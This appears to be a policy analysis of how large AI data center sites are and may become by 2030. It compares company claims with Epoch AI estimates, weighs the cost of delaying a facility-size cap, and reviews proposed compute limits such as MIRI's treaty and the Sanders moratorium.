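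### Cost and tenants

Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $12.9 billion for Colossus 1, $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 at 946 MW, $39.3 billion for New Carlisle, and $31.2 billion for Abilene. All four estimates are based on its standard rate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, so they cannot be used to compare how cheaply each owner built.

SpaceX, which owns the Memphis sites through SpaceXAI, said in a draft of its IPO filing that the first two clusters at Colossus 2 had cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. It later deleted the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At that rate, the clusters' 430 MW would have cost under $1.2 billion, but Epoch AI estimates $18.6 billion. SpaceX's figure must leave out the chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI site.

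The chips' owner is often not their main user. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1's capacity. According to the SpaceX filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Memphis sites, although either party can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The filing also says that SpaceX was then training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts Anthropic's share at roughly 325,000 processors across the Memphis sites and reports that Google has contracted for about 110,000. The coding company Cursor and the startup Reflection are also customers, and the US government runs classified work there.

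Because so many tenants share a campus, the largest site does not necessarily host the largest training run, and a cap on the whole campus would limit all the tenants together.

### Owners' claims and outside estimates

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running at one gigawatt. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reports his figures of 550,000 GB200 and GB300 processors and 1.5 GW by April. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, researchers at Epoch AI responded by publishing a satellite image and put the site's cooling capacity at only 350 MW.

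SpaceX's filing later supported Epoch AI. The first two clusters had about 110,000 processors each, with 210 MW of "compute power" in the first and 220 MW in the second. Epoch AI dates the second cluster to April. On that account, Musk's January figures were five times the true number of processors and about four times the true IT power.

In late September, Musk repeated his claim of 550,000 working GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's estimate at the time corresponded to 440,000. Its later estimate of 1.475 million H100e corresponds to about 580,000, so the claim probably became true in the autumn, at least eight months after he first made it.

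The June expansion is less certain than the first two clusters. The filing describes it as the next phase, with at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 MW. Epoch AI added the three phases to get 830 MW, treated this as the power of the GPU servers, and multiplied by its usual 1.14 to account for other equipment, which gives 946 MW. To check that the company had carried out the plan, Epoch AI also estimated how much power the visible equipment could support, and got about 850 MW from the cooling and 900 MW from the power supply. These checks support the estimate to within about 10%, but they cannot show that every rack contained chips.

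Other company statements have been close to the outside estimates. Anthropic said Colossus 1 had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW, while Epoch AI's estimates are 230,000 GPUs and 340 MW. Oracle gave a figure of 618 MW for six buildings at Abilene, exactly six times the 103 MW that Crusoe had reported for one.

SpaceX also publishes a total for the whole company. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites 1.4 GW from SpaceX's quarterly report for the second quarter of 2026, and New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* calls the figure "nameplate compute". Nameplate capacity normally means what equipment is rated for, whether or not it is running. Bavto (2026) gives earlier values from the company's chief financial officer. The table compares these company totals with the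 sum of Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and 2.

| End of quarter | SpaceX, nameplate compute (MW) | Epoch AI, IT power of both sites (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 400 | 278 | 1.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 1,000 | 579 | 1.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,400 | 1,286 | 1.1 |

Most of the gap in the first quarter of 2026 comes from timing. Epoch AI dates the second cluster at Colossus 2 to 6 April, just after the quarter ended, and including it would bring Epoch AI's total to 830 MW. SpaceX may have counted the equipment once it was installed, while Epoch AI waited for signs that it was working. The remaining differences could come from cooling power, smaller sites or errors in the estimates.

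Epoch AI notes that companies across the industry also differ in when they call a site operational. Some do so when it first draws power, others when the first cluster comes online. A treaty that relied on owners' declarations would have to define "operational" and require a figure for each site. SpaceX's 1.4 GW for the second quarter of 2026 is above a one-gigawatt cap, but Epoch AI estimates that neither of its two Memphis sites had reached 1 GW of IT power.

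## How large could single sites become by 2030, and what does delaying a cap cost?

Owners are already building sites with up to 2,263 MW of IT power, almost twice what Colossus 2 has now, and Epoch AI expects them to finish in 2028. Meta and OpenAI have announced campuses of 5 and 10 GW. If past growth continued, the largest site would reach 9 to 15 GW in 2030. Satellites can photograph the sites under construction, but the announced campuses exist largely as leases, budgets and statements, and the 2030 estimate assumes that growth will not slow. The timing matters as much as the final size, because Epoch AI expects the largest site to grow very little before autumn 2027 and a great deal soon afterwards.

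### What owners are building

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Sixteen sites in its data have a million H100e or will when finished. Most of the figures below come from Globaia (2026), a website that republished Epoch AI's dataset in September. The figures for Abilene, Hyperion and Prometheus come from later updates.

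| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e (millions) | Cost ($ billion) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | 4.53 | 85.7 | Q2 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 | 1.75 | 72.9 | Q1 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 | 5.10 | 66.3 | Q4 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 | 4.14 | 61.8 | Q1 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 | 1.82 | 58.0 | Q1 2027 |
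| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | 1,400 | 4.56 | 53.0 | Q4 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Undisclosed | 1,133 | 3.67 | 42.9 | Q4 2027 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1,022 | 1.16 | 38.7 | Q3 2028 |
| Goodnight, Texas | Possibly Google | 1,006 | 2.28 | 38.1 | Q4 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | 1,000 | 2.02 | 37.9 | Q1 2028 |
| Stargate Michigan | Oracle | 988 | 2.88 | 37.4 | Q4 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Oracle | 902 | 2.63 | 34.2 | Q4 2028 |
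| Google Fort Wayne, Indiana | Google | 863 | 2.94 | 32.7 | Q2 2028 |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | SoftBank | 857 | 2.50 | 32.5 | Q4 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1.02 | 31.2 | Complete |
| Crusoe Abilene Expansion | Microsoft | 672 | 1.71 | 25.5 | Q4 2027 |

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 13 American sites it tracked in November 2025 had about 2.5 million H100e between them. New Mexico alone would have twice that.

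The power figures are more reliable than the computing figures, which depend on chips that nobody has installed yet. New Mexico would have 1.4 times the IT power that Colossus 2 has today but 3.5 times the computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumes it will use much more efficient chips. With the chips now at Colossus 2, it would have about 2.1 million H100e instead of 5.1 million. These assumptions change quickly. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed that site at 3.62 million H100e. Two months later the dataset listed it at 4.56 million, with power unchanged at 1,400 MW.

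Apart from Shackelford's, the four completion dates at the very end of 2028 are rough estimates. For Milam, Epoch AI noted that sites have typically taken 2 to 2.5 years to get from land clearing to a gigawatt, which would have meant January 2028. It chose 31 December 2028 because delays are more common than early finishes. For New Mexico, it added a year to the date in a permit.

### A pause until late 2027

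Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 should grow from 1.475 million to 1.82 million H100 equivalents in early 2027, when its third building opens. Three larger sites should then open within about three months: Goodnight in October 2027, the second phase of Cedar Rapids in November, and Hyperion in January 2028. At half its peak speed, Hyperion could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 34 hours.

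Epoch AI calls this a return to trend. Extending its fitted line to July 2027 gives about 2.9 million H100e, and Colossus 2 would have 63% of that. Extending it to January 2028 gives 5.3 million, and Hyperion would have 78% of that.

The sites now under construction would fall behind the trend again later in 2028. By the end of that year, the trend reaches about 17.6 million H100e, over three times the planned size of the New Mexico site. At the usual pace of construction, a site that large would need to be well under way by now. A very fast builder might still manage it, since SpaceXAI took less than 16 months to bring Colossus 2 to 946 MW. But Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could take the record and concluded that growth faster than the trend was unlikely through 2028. Growth slower than the trend seems more likely than growth that keeps pace with it.

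### Announced campuses of 5 and 10 GW

Meta has raised Hyperion's budget several times. SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026) traces it from over $10 billion in late 2024 to $27 billion a year later and over $50 billion in July 2026, when Meta promised more than 5 GW of computing power. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the campus's cost above $200 billion and its expected power needs at ten gas-fired plants.

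Chips probably explain most of the gap between the two cost figures. At Epoch AI's standard rate, 5 GW of IT power costs about $190 billion, including chips. Meta's $50 billion works out to roughly $10 million per megawatt, which is close to the industry benchmark implied by SpaceX's deleted disclosure for a site without chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence so far that Meta will build 5 GW at this location alone. The new power stations there are for a load of 1.8 GW.

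OpenAI's largest announced campus is in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own the campus. OpenAI promises at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, including a $33 billion power plant. The first 800 MW of computing capacity should start in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. If SB Energy added capacity at an even pace, the campus would have about 5.4 GW at the end of 2030.

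Announcements often don't specify whether a power figure covers the whole campus or only its computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists the Michigan site at 1.4 GW, which evidently includes cooling, since the dataset gives the site 988 MW of IT power. If the Ohio figure also covers the whole campus, its computers would get between 7.1 and 8.3 GW of the 10 GW total.

SpaceX's target of 10 GW in 2027 is a company total, so SpaceX could meet it without building a single 10 GW site. Musk said he was "highly confident" that the company could build that much, and Tom's Hardware reports that analysts found this achievable if everything went well. The analysts counted 9 GW of potential capacity across all the SpaceX sites they track, including Memphis and Starbase in Texas.

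### Extrapolations to 2030

Pilz and colleagues, quoted by Human Progress, projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Their growth rates give about the same result when applied to Colossus 1, which had about 280 MW of IT power in spring 2025. Doubling that every year for five years gives about 9 GW. Multiplying its 200,000 chips by 1.6 each year gives about 2.1 million, close to the two million reported for the same projection.

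Epoch AI's newer growth rates give higher numbers. If IT power at the largest site keeps doubling every ten months from today's 1,246 MW, it will reach about 15 GW at the start of 2030. That is nearly as much as the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have now combined, and the site would cost about $570 billion. If its computing capacity multiplies by 3.3 each year, it would reach 53 million H100e. The 5th and 95th percentile growth rates in Epoch AI's simulations give 18 million and 196 million H100e, a range too wide to help choose a cap.

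Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.3 GW is a reasonable low estimate for the largest site in 2030, and about 5 GW is plausible if the Ohio campus or Hyperion grows as announced. Reaching 9 GW would require one of them to grow much faster than its published plans, and the announced plans don't support 15 GW by then.

### What could slow construction

Power has caused the best-documented delays. Finished tents at Prometheus have already had to wait for gas plants, and Epoch AI does not expect the last six tents to run until another plant opens in the third quarter of 2028. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expect Colossus 2's permitted turbines and grid supply to fall 300 MW short of its needs once it loses its extra turbines in mid-2027.

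Some owners avoid the grid. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells on that site. At Hyperion, by contrast, the grid equipment should be ready a year before the computers. Outsiders also have to discount requests for power for data centers that may never be built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for electricity without firm plans to build.

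GPUs and memory chips are scarce too, but for some owners electricity is the tighter limit, so more chips would not speed up their sites. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was chips in storage that he could not plug in.

Financing may constrain projects as they grow. Meta used a $27 billion deal that keeps debt off its balance sheet. In Ohio, Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Deutscher, would pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. A supplier's guarantee on that scale suggests lenders would not rely on OpenAI's credit alone. The later phases of such projects are the easiest to cancel if AI revenue disappoints.

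Residents can delay a site through zoning disputes, permit challenges and lawsuits, as at Colossus 2. But they may learn of an expansion too late to influence it. Fortune (2026) observed that projects like Hyperion can grow faster than communities can notice them or raise concerns.

Several dates have already moved. The next table compares Epoch AI's expectations from about June 2026 with its later estimates.

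| Milestone | Expected in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus reaches 1 million H100e | October 2026 | July 2028 |
| Goodnight opens its first building | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Shackelford opens its first building | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| Colossus 2 passes 1 million H100e | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| Abilene completes all eight buildings | November 2026 | By 1 November 2026 |

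Cedar Rapids may also be delayed. The September dataset listed it at 1.14 million H100e from mid-November 2026, but it was missing from Epoch AI's ranking of the five largest sites at the end of that month, even though the fifth-largest had only 769,000. Epoch AI had evidently moved the date or lowered the estimate.

Longer forecasts have missed by more. In January 2026, GlobeSt reported an Epoch AI projection of more than 1,360 MW at Prometheus by late 2026. If that figure included cooling, it meant 970 to 1,130 MW of IT power, but the site had 676 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW in Wisconsin by late 2027. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling at Epoch AI's default PUE for Microsoft. Microsoft has changed the site's design since the first forecast. The first building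 there went live early, according to W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*.

### Three measures of the cost of delay

A later cap has greater drawbacks if, by then, the largest site has grown, more sites exceed the level the parties want, or owners have spent more money that they will try to protect. The table shows these measures for a cap agreed on 1 January 2027 and for delays of 6, 12 and 24 months, with the level fixed at one million H100e. The ranges in brackets come from the 5th and 95th percentiles of Epoch AI's simulated growth rates.

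| Cap agreed | Largest site, on trend | Largest site, from construction plans | Sites with 1 million H100e or more | Capital in those sites | Capital in all tracked sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1 | 1.475 million H100e | 2 | $78 billion | $725 billion |
| July 2027 | ×1.8 (1.5–2.3) | 1.82 million (×1.2) | 3 | $106 billion | $982 billion |
| January 2028 | ×3.3 (2.3–5.1) | 4.14 million (×2.8) | 9 | $331 billion | $1,190 billion |
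| January 2029 | ×10.9 (5.3–26) | 5.10 million (×3.5) | 16 | $749 billion | $1,350 billion |

The two sites in the first row are Colossus 2 and Abilene. The third is Cedar Rapids, if its first phase is running by July 2027. The September dataset lists ten sites for the start of 2028, but Epoch AI has since moved Prometheus's date to July 2028, which leaves nine. New Carlisle's expansion would bring the count back to ten by the end of March 2028.

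On these plans, waiting until mid-2027 would add little to the size of the largest site but would add more sites at or near today's maximum. Apart from Cedar Rapids, both Prometheus and Fairwater Wisconsin would have around 900,000 H100e. Waiting another six months would have a much larger effect, putting six more sites above the line, with three times as much capital in them.

Capital in all tracked sites rises by $257 billion in the first half of 2027, although only one more site passes a million H100e, because much of the money would go to large sites not due to open until the end of the year. These totals are approximate because the September dataset spreads spending evenly between recorded stages of construction. They also exclude projects that have yet to break ground, which makes the January 2029 total too low.

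The count for January 2028 depends on a few uncertain dates. Epoch AI puts Hyperion and Stargate UAE at 1 January, so if both slipped by a day, the count would fall from nine sites to seven. If every unfinished site opened six months late, as Goodnight's first building may, only three would be above the line in January 2028 and twelve a year later. Delaying the cap by a year would then add only slightly more sites above the line than a six-month delay would on the current schedule.

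The result also depends on the unit. Measured by IT power, the largest site would grow to 1,531 MW in mid-2027, 1,632 MW at the start of 2028 and 2,263 MW by the end of that year, or 1.8 times its present size. Delay therefore appears to matter less for a cap set in megawatts, but only because megawatts leave out the gains from better chips. Of the sixteen sites above a million H100e at the end of 2028, only ten would have at least 1,000 MW of IT power.

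### The case for waiting

Colossus 2 passed a million H100e only in June 2026, so governments have little experience of what developers can do with sites of that size. A year of results could show whether larger sites produce more dangerous models or whether improvements in software matter more. If the link to size is weak, a cap would restrict useful services for little benefit. But this evidence comes from running the sites a cap would restrict. Waiting for it makes sense if governments could respond in time to a bad result, but much less if a single training run could produce a system they could not contain.

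Verification is improving. Epoch AI tracked 13 large sites in November 2025 and 99 a year later. It estimated that it covered 26% of global AI computing capacity in mid-2026 and 45% later that year. An early cap would rely on poorer data, such as the inflated June estimate for Prometheus. Governments could, however, require owners to declare their sites now, then agree on a limit after checking the declarations.

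A badly chosen cap could also be hard to correct, because the parties would have to negotiate again to change it. If the cap were too low, governments might ignore it or abandon the agreement, while a cap that was too high could encourage some owners to build larger sites than they otherwise would have. But waiting could push the cap higher, because the owners of nine large sites would have more reason to demand a high cap than the owners of two.

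Owners who expect exemptions for existing sites also have a reason to build faster while governments deliberate. An early cut-off date for new projects would weaken that incentive, even if the parties did not settle the size of the cap until mid-2027.

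## What numerical limits on AI facilities have been proposed?

No proposal in the table below would set a maximum size for an AI facility. Several impose other requirements based on size. The European Union requires owners to report on data centers above a threshold, as the United States did for a time with AI clusters. MIRI's draft treaty would add international monitoring. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of AI data centers in the United States but let existing ones keep running. The outright prohibitions apply to training runs or to AI systems in operation. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, proposed two of them in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

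| Author | Date | Number | Unit | Legal effect above the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, Energy Efficiency Directive | 2023 | 500 | kW of IT power | Report energy and water use | In force |
| President Biden, Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10²⁰ | FLOP/s per cluster | Report location and capacity | Revoked |
| MIRI, draft treaty | 2025 | 16 | H100e per cluster | Declare the chips, keep them in a monitored facility | Proposal |
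| MIRI, staged variant | 2025 | 100,000, then 10,000 | H100e per data center | The same, starting with the largest | Proposal |
| Sanders (Senate), Ocasio-Cortez (House) | March and June 2026 | 20, or any size if used for AI "at scale" | MW | No construction or upgrading | Bill |
| MIRI, draft treaty | 2025 | 10²⁴ | FLOP per training run | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 2025 | 10²⁷ and 10²⁰ | FLOP per training run, FLOP/s per running system | Prohibition | Proposal |

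The highest proposed limit for a facility is 100,000 H100e, in MIRI's staged variant. With the chips now at Colossus 2, that much compute would draw about 84 MW of IT power, a twelfth of a gigawatt. The lowest limit, 16 H100e, would draw about 13 kW.

### Reporting

Data centers in the European Union with at least 500 kW of computing power must report their energy and water consumption, according to a news report quoted in Halligan's *EU citizens protest the build-out of data centers*. Five standard Nvidia racks reach that threshold. The rule is meant to promote energy efficiency, so it applies whether or not the computers run AI. The European Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centers, which it plans to propose in the second quarter of 2027. These standards would affect how efficiently a site uses power but would not limit its size.

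President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large clusters to tell the Commerce Department where each cluster was and how much computing power it had, so that the government would know who could train the most powerful models. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which the department could replace.

The order did not specify a number format for its threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which equals about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed or about 101,000 at their 16-bit speed. Both counts were well above the largest known cluster in October 2023. A year later, the format determined whether Colossus 1 reached the threshold, since its 100,000 H100s had about twice the threshold capacity at 8 bits but fell 1% short at 16. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

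### Monitoring above 16 chips

MIRI's draft treaty would move the vast majority of the world's AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how they were used. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent its development until then. The coalition would limit the computation in each training run, and to enforce that limit it would have to know where the chips were and what their owners used them for. The 16-chip threshold determines which clusters the coalition would have to find.

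A large data center could stay in place under its present owner. Inspectors would confirm that its chips were switched off, doing work unrelated to AI, or running permitted AI such as older models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Another reason to gather the chips is that other countries could destroy them more easily if a government kept violating the treaty, according to MIRI's notes on the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

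Combining small clusters would, if anything, make some monitored sites larger, and MIRI expects owners might have to build extra capacity to make room.

MIRI's main reason for choosing 16 is the time that an undeclared cluster would need to break the training limits:

Training time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved)

Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit format at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to complete a training run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner of an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore reach the lower limit, above which the treaty requires approval and monitoring, in about a week. Reaching the upper limit, above which the treaty prohibits training, would be possible but impractical. MIRI considers small training runs an acceptable risk as long as the treaty also bans research into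 more capable AI.

Most private owners should also fall below the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and a few old gaming consoles would not reach the limit. Companies would exceed it quickly, since a single Nvidia rack with 72 GB200 processors has about eleven times the permitted computing capacity.

One reason not to set the limit lower is that smaller clusters are harder to detect. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power use, and MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. It is unsure whether they could find those with 1,000, and it expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find those, governments would need other evidence, such as compulsory declarations, chip sellers' records and interviews with technicians who build data centers.

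These are MIRI's judgments, and the public record suggests that even sites of 10,000 could be hard to find. A site of that size needs only about 8 to 13 MW of IT power with the chips used at Colossus 2 or New Carlisle, and Epoch AI already has difficulty finding sites below 100 MW. Intelligence services have informants, better satellites and access to financial records, but they would have to find many sites that public analysts have missed.

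MIRI admits that a threshold of 16 would be hard to enforce, but the agency administering the treaty could set it even lower, for instance at eight. According to a footnote to the treaty's definitions on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 16 is twice the limit that MIRI's book of the same name describes as clearly safe, but is "likely still safe for some time yet".

In the staged variant, countries would declare and centralize data centers above 100,000 H100e within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This schedule would give intelligence services time to improve their searches, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips in secret data centers. MIRI compares this staged approach with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. A treaty that stopped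 after the first stage would place sites above 100,000 H100e under monitoring but still allow them to grow.

Centralization could become unnecessary if chips had secure built-in controls that let inspectors monitor them remotely. MIRI cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that an ideal version of these controls would take two to five years to develop, and it found little progress in the following year. It is more hopeful about adding controls to existing chips, which it thinks could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

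### Would 64 chips be low enough?

In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter argued that 16 chips was too strict. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match them, far longer than anyone expects the ban to last. The commenter suggested choosing a threshold at which an undeclared cluster would need about 50 years to produce a frontier model. As a precaution, the calculation assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation required by a factor of ten:

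5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10 ÷ 50 years ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5) ≈ 64 chips

MIRI's authors replied that the disagreement came mostly from the training limit. They want to prevent training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 500 times lower than the commenter's starting figure. They also recommended using the H100's 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would cut the commenter's answer to 32 chips.

At that speed, 64 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The commenter's number would therefore still keep 2025's largest training runs out of reach, but it would allow runs above MIRI's limit. The choice between 16 and 64 chips depends on whether the limit needs to be as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

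Scher and colleagues defend the limit as a precaution. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Some models close to the frontier in 2025 had used only a few times more than 10²⁴ FLOP, with about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The same amount of computation also produces more capable models as algorithms and data improve, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about what 10²⁴ FLOP could produce in ten or twenty years.

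The commenter's higher limit relies heavily on a tenfold allowance for better algorithms. A participant in the discussion objected that algorithms had improved by more than that in the past 50 years. MIRI's treaty would restrict research on algorithms, and if those restrictions worked, a tenfold allowance might be enough. If they failed, 16 chips could also prove too many. Memory constraints also favor the higher limit, because a frontier training run would not fit in the memory of such a small cluster, however long its owner was willing to wait.

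### A halt to construction above 20 MW

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. A site would count as an AI data center if its maximum power capacity or peak load exceeded 20 MW and it had either liquid cooling or racks that could receive at least 20 kW each. A site where developers build or run AI models "at scale" would also count, regardless of its power demand.

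The tests for racks and cooling narrow the 20 MW threshold considerably. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) puts the largest data center of 2010, in downtown Chicago, at 100 MW, so a threshold based on power alone would have covered data centers that predate the AI boom. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kW and does not need liquid cooling. Still, the tests would cover some computers that have little to do with AI. Frontier, the US government's scientific supercomputer, draws more than 20 MW at full load and has liquid cooling, so the government could not upgrade it even if it never ran an AI model.

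The bill does not define "at scale" in its clause on AI, so a company with a 5 MW server hall for its chatbot couldn't be sure whether it was allowed to add a rack. Regulators or courts would have to decide, and a broad reading could make the 20 MW threshold irrelevant for AI companies.

The bill's reference to the whole site's peak load suggests that the 20 MW includes cooling. If so, it is enough for about 17,000 to 20,000 H100e of the chips at Colossus 2. The bill gives no reason for this number. Its findings are mostly about AI in general: predictions by executives that AI will replace most office workers, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that it will wipe out humanity, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Only one finding is about the size of a site, and it describes Meta's data center in Louisiana as the size of Manhattan, with three times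 the electricity use of New Orleans.

The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to stop new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and give nearby communities a veto over them. Until then, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

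Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors. In her office's statement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, and blamed the lack of federal AI laws. Both sponsors intend the halt partly to make Congress legislate. Halting all large projects would put more pressure on the industry than a cap that affected only a few sites.

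Critics of a national halt object mainly to its cost. In *Reason*'s *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to the tax revenue that data centers bring to local governments. Christian Britschgi of *Reason* argues that data center owners pay for new power plants, which often lowers prices for other customers. The magazine adds that towns can already refuse a data center, so a national halt takes the choice away from places that want one. Refusing a data center may be a reasonable way for a town to address noise or water use, but it cannot reduce a risk that a model trained elsewhere poses to everyone.

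The most common objection is that China would benefit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, suggested renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", and the Democratic senator John Fetterman called a moratorium "China First". Some people who want to stop AI development largely agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The proposed export ban would keep American chips from China, but it would not directly affect sites that use Huawei's.

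Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, are more optimistic about the US acting alone. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. Whether or not they are right, the objection is much weaker against an international cap that China accepted than against a national halt.

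States have considered halts of their own. New York's S.9144 would stop permits for new data centers for at least three years. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that the biggest cloud companies use. *Energy & data centers*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are challenging in court a 500 MW site planned near the tribe's land, and that the state has yet to decide whether the order covers it.

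### Limits on models and on the use of chips

Most recent proposals for slowing AI do not mention facility size. Aguirre proposes limiting training to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would allow a run twice the size of Grok 4's. The compute cap in the treaty that Miotti co-wrote also applies to training. Aguirre's other limit is closer to a hardware cap, since it restricts the speed of each system to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak 8-bit speed of about 50,500 H100s. However, one site could run many such systems at once.

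Lifland, Halstead and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and has also published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. For the United States, they describe four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of each company's computing capacity for serving outside customers, for example 70%, and for safety research whose results it must publish, for example 25%;
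- a ban on using a company's newest models to automate AI research until perhaps nine months after their training ends;
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would estimate.

The second option would leave 5% of a company's chips for everything else. For a company with as many chips as Colossus 2, that would be about 74,000 H100e, nearly as many as the world's largest site had in August 2024. A company could also double its capacity for secret research by doubling its total number of chips, unless regulators adjusted the shares.

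Such rules are difficult to check from outside. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, under which companies would log every job on their chips. Their example reduces research on new capabilities from 66% of a company's computing capacity to 20%. They argue that basic logging would not be reliable enough because companies would have strong reasons to misclassify jobs, but they think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% despite this incentive. That would be more precise than outside estimates of a site's power, but auditors would need extensive access to the companies' internal records.

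Politicians and executives have also concentrated on models. Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026) lists five federal efforts, ranging from incident reports to compulsory shutdown mechanisms. As he describes them, none limits the size of a site, even though his organization, the Center for a Sustainable Coast, is concerned about data centers themselves. One of the five is a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that executives could go to prison for violations and that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027.

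Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects both a ban and a full pause. On 30 November 2026, he proposed safety tests before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI objected that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic could comply with the plan as outlined regardless of the size of its sites.

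### Why nobody has proposed a gigawatt ceiling

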